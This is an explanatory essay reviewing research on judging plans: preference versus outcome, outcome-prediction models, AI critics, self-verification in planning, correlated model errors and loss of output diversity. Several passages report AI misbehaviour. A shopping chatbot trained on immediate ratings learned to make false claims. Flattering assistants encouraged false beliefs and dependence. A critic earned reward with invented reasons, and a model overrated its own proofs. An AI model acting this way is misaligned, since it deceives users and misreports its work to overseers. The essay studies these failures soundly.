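Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people choose the plans that help them. They used 150 math word problems and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. They had four language models write two plans for each question. The plans gave step-by-step guidance without revealing any answers. For a question about where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

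The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. Before each question, about two-thirds of them compared the two plans and either picked the one they expected to help them answer more quickly or accurately, or called a tie. They then received one of the two at random and saw it one step at a time. They had 180 seconds to answer, with either a calculator or a web search. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

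A plan counted as helpful if people got the right answer on their first try and got it fast. Simple averages could mislead, because a poor plan might happen to go to the strongest participants. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each task together:

P(correct on first try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

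Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when answered with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. Preference models use the same curve for gaps between scores, so with γ = 1, a participant whose skill exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of success. A similar formula links skill and difficulty to the time taken for correct answers. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower β helped more.

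Most participants preferred the more helpful plan in 152 of the 300 pairs and the less helpful one in 129, with 19 ties. The table shows how often each method of choosing picked the more helpful plan, counting a tie as half.

| Way of choosing between two plans | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as an AI judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six preference models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
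| GPT-4o's own success in carrying out the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions in each subject, random guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%, so most of these figures are compatible with chance. The preference models were better at predicting participants' preferences, agreeing with them 53% to 67% of the time. The models had learned something about people's choices, but those choices did little to predict which plan would work.

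The table probably understates the link between preference and benefit, because only eight or nine people tried each plan. If one plan leads 80% of people to the right answer and another leads 70%, the better plan would come out ahead only about 69% of the time with nine people on each, so even a perfect judge would often seem wrong. A second test avoids this problem. Balepur and colleagues assigned plans at random, so they could compare people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the one they had passed over. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This rules out one explanation for the gap between preference and benefit, that each person knows what works for them but averaging hides it.

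Both plans in each pair had passed a manual check, and people given a plan generally did better than people who wrote their own. The study is therefore better evidence about choosing between two reasonable plans than about rejecting a terrible one.

### What drew people to worse plans

Participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they preferred plans with a repetitive vocabulary, which may look more orderly. Five such surface features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in participants' preferences and 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter plans did help in trivia, so the preference for brevity was not always a mistake.

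Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some of the preferred plans had flaws that appeared only when people used them. One used a single search to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated, and that search led someone to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded. In another pair, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that gave the wrong answer to a correct plan with an unnecessary final step about rounding.

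People also picked familiar methods that helped them less. In one problem, participants had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game. Most picked the plan that used season totals and divided at the end. Of those who used that plan, 30% succeeded, compared with all of those who used the other plan, which worked with points per game from the start.

Most failures on the least helpful plans happened when people or the GPT-4o agent made a mistake carrying out a correct step. For example, one person who had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" counted six instead of seven. An expert who checks only whether a relocation plan is correct could therefore approve one that tired staff will get wrong at night.

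Preference models may be an even worse guide when an AI agent will carry out the plan. Each of the six models picked the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent only 35% to 43% of the time. In trivia, this may be partly because the models tended to pick plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer.

### Judgments before and after the work

A puzzle takes three minutes, but in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed research ideas through months of work. They recruited 43 researchers and assigned each an idea for a new way of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones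 that other experts had given the ideas alone.

| Average score out of 10 | Idea alone | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas were rated higher on paper but slightly lower once someone had tried them. With 43 ideas, that final difference could be chance. The fall in the AI ideas' scores was much larger and is less likely to be chance.

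Screening works only if early scores predict which ideas will do well later, and here they hardly did. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the early scores might still have some predictive value.

Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the project would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After execution, almost all reviewers considered how well the method performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea included an experiment on a dataset that does not exist, much like the clinic plan with the imaginary grant. Six others proposed evaluations by human experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to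 save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

### Approval after the result

People often revise their opinion when they learn what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers. The first version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the second from ratings given after the customers found out something about how the purchase had turned out. Two hundred people then tried the chatbots and, at the end of the conversation, rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements, the average ratings were 2.65 for the first version and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

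A preference model that perfectly predicted the immediate ratings would have scored the two chatbots about the same. But the chatbot trained on those ratings had learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had a resolution it lacked.

People's later approval accounts only for the mistakes they discover. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations in which Claude might have encouraged false beliefs or users had handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Flagged conversations received more approval than average. Approval was much lower where users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, but the classifier often identified those cases by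 the users' expressions of regret, so low approval is unsurprising. Where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

The fact that people follow advice doesn't show that it helped them, either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Advice can also do harm that its recipient doesn't mind. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

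### Predicting results instead of preferences

If preferences are a poor guide to results, developers can train a model to predict the results directly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from published AI papers. The correct answer for each pair was the idea that had won on more of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea.

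The trained system was right 77% of the time, and untrained GPT-4.1 with the same search tool was right about 52% of the time. The 52% may somewhat understate the untrained model's ability, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. The system also got 21 of 33 pairs right involving unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the same project as Si and colleagues' study. This result is encouraging but weak, because random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

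Outcome models can also rely on superficial features. Wen and colleagues listed 289 features the system might rely on, such as how specialised an idea was. The system was right 81% of the time when a feature pointed to the better idea and 69% of the time when it pointed to the worse one, so it apparently relied on some of these features, but not entirely.

Newer general models can predict some experimental results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much 288 proposed changes would improve or worsen programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual effects, compared with about 0.36 for Kimi K3, which came last. All five models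 underestimated the size of large effects.

In the statistical model used earlier, a correlation of 0.7 is enough to screen well. If a manager discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of a large set, she would lose an excellent plan about 0.2% of the time and keep an awful one about 15% of the time. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first would, on average, deliver about 70% of the best idea's gain. But the test was easier than judging a clinic move. The models saw the existing program, its score and usually the exact change in the code, and half of the ideas came from requests to make the score worse.

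Records of similar attempts also help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving models the results of past experiments from the same setting raised the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings of new experiments by 0.27. When models used such records to choose which experiments to run on a fixed budget, the best gain they found rose by 15.8%, or by 11.6% when the records came from other settings. A manager might therefore get more from reports of how ten other clinics moved than from a newer model.

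These successes come mostly from computing experiments with numerical scores. In *SciPredict*, a test on experiments in the natural sciences, the best models of 2026 were right 26% of the time, the weakest 14%, and experts about 20%. Unlike the models, the experts knew which results they could predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. The manager could ask a removal firm which parts of a forecast anyone could reasonably make, and treat the rest as unknown.

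### When outcomes come too late or cost too much

Outcome labels are expensive. Carrying out the 43 ideas in Si and colleagues' study took about 4,400 hours. At the rates they paid, each idea cost around $2,700 in wages and bonuses, not counting computing and reviews. An expert can compare two proposals in minutes. Wen and colleagues avoided most of this expense by using other researchers' published results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) did the same with public leaderboards. Its small trained models matched or beat leading general-purpose models, though the paper did not test how well they shortlist ideas in practice.

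A clinic may move once in thirty years, so its manager will see the result of only one plan. Even an organisation that carries out many plans doesn't learn how the ones its screen rejected would have turned out. A laboratory can run a few rejected experiments to check whether the screen was right, but a clinic can't carry out a plan it believes will endanger patients.

Outcomes also depend on who does the work. Sherburn points out that two programmers can follow the same description correctly and get different scores. The implementer made little difference in Bansal and colleagues' tests, where 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result when a different model implemented them. It would matter more in a clinic, where a good removal crew can make up for a bad plan.

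Where real outcomes are unavailable, simulated ones may help. The better chatbot in Liang and colleagues' study learned from ratings of simulated results. The simulation did not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes. The manager could give a separate model each plan's list of actions, without the persuasive introduction, and have it forecast the results. Readers would then see the forecast before they choose. The forecast could still be wrong, and Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

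### What outcome measures leave out

Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for measured helpfulness risks a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect, and they do not conclude that developers should ignore preferences. Their measure of helpfulness includes correct answers and time taken, but not whether a plan was tedious or pleasant to follow. That omission could matter a great deal in a clinic, though it matters little in a three-minute puzzle.

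Suppose the manager judges plans by cost, days of closure and missed appointments. A plan that makes the nurses work three weekends in a row might do best on all three. The nurses know better than any forecasting model how those weekends would affect them, and they can tell most of this from the plan's description. Almost anyone would reject the plan to cancel the appointments of patients who won't complain, but it might also do well on her measures if the clinic records those appointments as cancelled rather than missed.

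Someone also has to decide which outcomes count and how much. If a forecast shows that one plan costs £8,000 more and closes the clinic for two fewer days, people still have to judge whether the two days are worth the money. A preference model can help with that judgment once the plan's description includes the forecast.

Whether people accept a plan can also affect how well it works. A nurse who hates the weekend plan can call in sick or resign, and then the clinic may not open on time.

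## What does a written critique add to a score?

Before anyone chooses a plan, a critic can point out the kind of fault that people often miss when comparing plans on paper. Suppose a preference model gives one of the clinic's relocation plans a score of 0.3, the lowest of the twenty. The manager can't tell from the number whether the problem is a dangerous step, a high price or clumsy prose. A critic that reads the same plan writes that the vaccine fridge leaves the old building on Friday but the electrician doesn't connect the new pharmacy until Sunday, so the vaccines would go two days without refrigeration.

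She can check this objection by finding two dates in the plan and calling the pharmacist. If the critic misread a date, she can discard the objection. If the objection is right, she may be able to keep the plan by hiring a portable fridge for the weekend, a fix she couldn't have found from the score alone. Checking the score would be much harder because it predicts what people would prefer. She would have to ask many people to compare the plans, which is the work she hoped to avoid by using a model.

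A written critique loses its advantage over a score if its objections are as hard to check as they were to find. An objection that names a step in the plan and a fact about the world is usually easy to check, but one like "staff morale may suffer" is not. A list of objections also doesn't rank the plans. Six small faults may matter less than a single fatal one, so someone still has to judge how serious each fault is.

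### How researchers train a critic

The simplest critic is a general language model with an instruction. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a model reviews each step taken by a customer-service agent and states whether the step matters to the outcome and whether it was a mistake. If it was, the model explains the error in one sentence and then gives the correct action. Designers also have to tell a critic when not to object. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) instructs its critic not to reject a repeated action if the first attempt failed only because of a syntax error that the agent has since fixed.

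Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to critique summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. The same models also learned to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary in response to a critique.

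The researchers then asked people to find faults in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Those given critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. On summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

A model's written critiques can help people find real flaws, not just persuade them to accept bad objections. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers who had the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for readers who didn't. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from readers with help to be valid, and 73% of those from readers without it, so the extra critiques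 were nearly as sound as the rest. Readers with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

The study also suggests that a score can contain information that a critique leaves out. The researchers had the model write several summaries, then picked the best one using either the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw or people's judgments of how serious the model's written criticisms were. They picked better summaries with the model's estimates, and the gap did not clearly shrink with larger models. The clinic manager should therefore look again at a plan that gets a low score but no serious objection, because the model may have detected a fault that it left out of its critique.

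### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews computer code. When a critic is trained on ordinary answers, nobody can be sure what its critiques have missed, because nobody knows all the faults in those answers. McAleese and colleagues solved this problem by planting faults in the answers themselves.

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug, and described it as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
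2. The same contractors ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They also rated whether each critique caught the bug, left out anything serious, or included invented or trivial faults.
3. The researchers trained a preference model on these rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the preference model scored highly.
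4. For each new piece of code, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of its score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus gave longer critiques, with more real bugs and more false ones.

Reviewers who did not know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a contractor's in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference in bugs caught mainly to the contractors making fewer comments. They estimate that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much initial training to match it.

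CriticGPT invented faults and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their edited reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented or trivial faults. Compared with reviews that contractors wrote alone, the edited reviews were far more complete but contained more of these faults. So the contractors contributed mostly by checking CriticGPT's objections and removing the bad ones, which they could not have done with only a score.

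The critic also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The difference may be partly because the critic picked out the worse answers and partly because the critiques helped people see what was wrong. Still, about three-quarters of the reported problems did not seem serious to the person checking them.

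### The cost of a false alarm

OpenAI later put a stronger code critic into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. The critic can read the whole codebase and run the code, rather than seeing only the changed lines. In their tests, this access helped it find more of the serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms. A critic reviewing the clinic's plan would probably benefit in the same way from seeing the fridge's manual, the lease and the electrician's booking.

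The team chose to let the critic miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. Suppose an objection has probability p of being right. If it is right, it saves S. Checking it costs V, and a false alarm does damage F, for example by making people ignore the next objection. By the team's rule, the objection is worth raising if

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

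or, rearranged, if

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Say the clinic's vaccines are worth £3,000, the check costs £10 of the manager's time, and a false alarm does £40 of damage. The threshold is then 50/3,040, or about 1.6%, so an objection with a 2% chance of being right is worth raising. For a misspelt street name that would cost £5 to correct later, the threshold is 50/45, which is higher than any probability can be, so the critic should leave the misspelling out even when it is certain. A critic that requires the same confidence for every objection will therefore raise too many trivial ones or hold back important ones.

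Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments. This is encouraging, but a programmer may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a sound one. The figure also leaves out bugs the critic missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

### Checking the critic's objections

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Experts marked proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic had to list a proof's faults and give it a mark, and its reward was higher the closer its mark was to the expert's.

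The critic could still earn this reward if it gave a flawed proof the right mark but invented the reason. A clinic critic trained this way might correctly reject the vaccine plan but wrongly claim that the new floor is too weak. The manager would then waste a day checking the floor and never ask about the fridge.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the mark, and multiplied the critic's reward by this judgment. The critiques' average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the marks stayed just as accurate. The second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the real improvement may be smaller. The researchers also found that models can check a stated fault more easily than they can find one. The same is true for the manager. In the last two rounds of training, repeated critiques and second checks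 replaced the experts' marking entirely, and the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

When one model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate critic easily found flaws. The researchers reduced this by basing about a quarter of the reward on how accurate the self-assessment was. For the hardest problems, the finished system checked each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

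Repeated checks help catch flaws that a critic sometimes notices, but not flaws it can never recognise. If the critic has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw on each check, and the checks are independent, the flaw has about a 0.1% chance of going unnoticed in all 64 checks.

### Can a model check its own plan?

Researchers in automated planning have tested critics on tasks where a program can determine for certain whether a plan works. Each action in these tasks has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The program goes through the actions in order, checking that each one's preconditions hold and that the last action reaches the goal.

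Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve such problems, critique its own solutions and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced its critiques with those of a checking program. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved on each task. For the last column, GPT-4 made 15 fresh attempts without feedback, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

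| Task | First attempt | GPT-4 critiques itself | Program says only right or wrong | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Colouring a graph | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made three of the four results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of how well it checked answers, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected 15% of the correct plans and accepted 19% of the faulty ones.

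The table also compares telling the model only whether its plan is correct with telling it what is wrong. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback made little difference and that most of the gain came from having many attempts and a reliable checker. The results on three of the tasks fit that conclusion. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. GPT-4 was already much better at Blocksworld than at the other tasks, which may be why it could use the advice. A critique seems to add most when the model receiving it is already able to repair the plan.

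In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly from this line of work that language models can neither plan nor verify plans on their own, and should suggest plans for other programs to check. In their design, a language model drafts a plan and a group of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, including timing, resources and preconditions. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge style and people's preferences. A controller combines the objections into a new instruction, and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only after every hard critic has passed it.

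With a checking program as the critic, success on Blocksworld reached 82% within 15 rounds. On a travel-planning test, the best earlier method solved 0.7% of problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but most problems remained unsolved.

Later results contradict the claim that models can't check plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% without any outside checker. When a perfect checker replaced the model's own critiques, the rate was 91.5%. The model was instructed to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the new state of the blocks. The final verdict was the majority vote of five such critiques.

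Most of the gain depended on the step-by-step instruction. On a harder set with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full instruction raised success from about 56% without critique to 79.5%. Success was only 64% when the researchers removed the rules of the task and the three-step procedure, and 57.5% when they also stopped asking the model to verify each action. A manager who asks a critic whether a plan is good may therefore learn very little. She should learn more by asking it to go through the plan hour by hour and write down where the vaccines are, whether the fridge has power, and who is responsible.

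Gemini's remaining errors also differed in kind from GPT-4's. It seldom rejected a correct plan, but it did pass faulty ones, which left it about 13 percentage points below a perfect checker on the harder set. Passing a faulty plan is usually the worse error in screening.

Models have since become much better at making plans, too. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in one commonly used earlier test. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best specialised planning program solved 234. When random strings replaced all the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. An external program checked whether the plans were valid, so the test shows that models can plan but does not measure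 how well they check their own plans.

The case for external checkers now rests on reliability and cost rather than on any general inability of language models. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), a checking program identifies which action fails and which condition it lacks, and a language model revises only that part of the plan. One fault the program looks for is a step that undoes a condition which an earlier step established and the plan still needs. The clinic's plan has this fault if an engineer connects the fridge on Friday and the decorators switch off the power on Saturday.

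However, a checking program applies only the rules it has. Without a rule that vaccines need a working fridge, it will pass a plan that ruins them. Language models can help here. Kambhampati and colleagues used one to list the kinds of critic that a travel plan needs, with only light human supervision. The clinic could have a model draft the rules, ask the pharmacist to correct them, and use a program to apply them to all twenty plans.

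### When a critic makes the result worse

A bad critic does more harm if a system acts on its objections automatically. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied critics that guide an automated search for good machine-learning models. The search kept the best result found so far, so it could tolerate random mistakes by the critic, but consistent mistakes did lasting damage. For example, a critic that objects to every gradual move would keep steering the planning system away from what may be the clinic's best option. More capable critics did less harm, but no level of ability made a critic safe for every task. The paper advises running the same search with and without the critic before trusting it.

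A similar test works for a single objection. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. The researchers keep a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. They added the second condition because a model can reach the right answer after a vague or irrelevant critique that didn't help. A clinic has no answer key, but the manager could ask the pharmacist to compare the original and revised plans without saying which is which.

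### Do several critics find more than one?

Drexler wants the critics in his open agency model to be "diverse" and "independent" so that the system can tolerate faults in its parts. He argues that big projects such as building a factory already call for separate planning, management and auditing, and that merging them into one opaque system would have major drawbacks without making anything simpler.

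Adding critics greatly reduces the share of serious faults that go unnoticed if the critics are independent. If each critic misses 20% of serious faults, five independent critics would all miss the same fault only 0.03% of the time. But if half of those misses, or 10% of all serious faults, are faults that no language model notices, a second critic reduces the share missed from 20% to about 11%, and three more reduce it only to about 10%.

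Models' errors overlap more than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

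Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone, or because the answer key itself is mistaken and good models agree on an answer marked wrong. The measure is also how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often two critics overlook the same fault in a plan. The agreement is still evidence against treating five models as five independent opinions.

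Buying critics from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and about 7 points more often in the second. The errors of accurate models overlapped more than those of weak ones, even across companies. A manager who picks the five best models may therefore get five critics that make largely the same mistakes.

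Kim and colleagues also simulated a screening problem in which twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, and good screens should all reject them. But when one model wrongly marked an applicant down, other firms' models were likely to make the same error, and the same could happen to an unusual but sound plan.

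The overlap matters most when the proposer and the critic are the same model. OpenAI's code critic shares its underlying model with Codex, which writes much of the code the critic reviews. Programmers acted on 46% of the critic's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on code written by people. In tests on known bugs, the critic also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code. The gap is modest, and Trębacz and colleagues regard the critic as similarly effective on both. But they say they have no clean way to measure whether a model overlooks its own kind of mistake, and their test included only bugs that people had already confirmed.

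Adding critics can mean losing more sound plans, even when the critics are independent. If each one wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans and a single objection discards a plan, five critics would discard 41% of them. The manager can avoid most of this loss by checking each objection before rejecting a plan. She should also choose critics with different information. A program that tracks the fridge's power supply and a pharmacist who knows how long the vaccines keep will probably catch more problems than two extra language models reading the same description.

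## Can models surface alternatives that people had not considered?

A model can suggest plans that nobody at the clinic had thought of, and most of its mistakes will do little harm. If the manager recognises a suggestion as bad, she loses only a few minutes, whereas if a screen wrongly discards a good plan, she never learns that it existed. Suppose reading a suggestion costs £5 of her time and one in fifty saves the clinic £2,000. Reading fifty suggestions then costs £250, so they are well worth having even though 49 are useless.

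Mistaken suggestions do little harm only if she recognises the mistakes. Readers miss the flaw in the goods-lift plan, so she might well adopt it. A suggested plan therefore needs the same forecasts and critiques as any other.

She will also carry out only one plan, so a list of suggestions is about as useful as the best plan on it. Suppose she can pick out the best of five. If their true values vary independently, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the five are variations on one idea, with a correlation of 0.9 between their values, it is only 0.37 above. The five highest-scoring plans from a hundred drafts will often be such variations, because similar plans get similar scores.

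### Building a short list

Repeatedly asking a model to improve its ideas is a poor way to get variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas from language models, found that repeated refinement converged on the same supposedly novel features, such as scents. Giving the model varied, task-relevant starting points restored variety about as well as having people identify the problems to solve. The manager could ask for ten plans that start from a patient who can't travel, ten from the vaccine fridge and ten from the budget.

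Next she removes near-duplicates. She should compare what the plans do, not their wording. She might describe each plan by where patients go during the move, who carries the equipment and when the clinic closes. If two plans differ in only one of these, she keeps the one with the higher score.

The preference model then discards the clearly inferior plans and helps to fill the list. A simple rule is to take the highest-scoring plan first, then keep adding the plan with the best score after deducting points for resemblance to those already chosen. If the deduction is 2 points, a second version of the gradual move falls from 1.9 to −0.1, and a plan to borrow rooms from a neighbouring practice is added instead, with a score of 0.8. A larger deduction gives a more varied list with lower scores.

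Finally, she needs to see what each plan gives up. With invented figures, her list might look like this.

| Plan | Cost | Days closed | Chance of a serious delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one department at a time | £40,000 | 0 | 2% |
| Borrow rooms from a neighbouring practice | £32,000 | 0 | 8% |
| Move in a single night | £25,000 | 1 | 20% |
| Close for a week | £33,000 | 5 | 10% |

Closing for a week is worse than borrowing rooms on every count, so she can drop it unless it has an advantage the table leaves out. Each of the other three is best on at least one count or offers a compromise, so she can keep them without a score.

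### Why a model's drafts resemble each other

Language models' answers lose much of their variety during the training that makes the models useful. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

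| Stage of training | Version that reasons before answering | Version that answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preference comparisons | −4 | −23 |
| Practising tasks with checkable answers | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Preference training explains only part of the loss of variety. The reasoning version had learned from the answers of just two other models, which left little variety for later stages to remove. The direct version learned from more sources and kept more variety until it was trained on preference comparisons. Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the variety on average.

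Some of this loss of variety is harmless, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also gives fewer different answers. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one programming task, but 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, the number of effectively distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories in over 97% of comparisons. The reasoning version's stories also used more varied wording than the original model's but differed less in meaning, so a check for near-duplicates that compares only words would miss the loss.

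*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why preference training can narrow a model's output. The usual method rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Suppose that model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. The best policy under this method then gives them in the ratio

A : B = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

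With β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, or about 58 times for each time it gives the other answer. It then rarely gives the answer that 40% of people prefer, although a short list is supposed to contain such answers.

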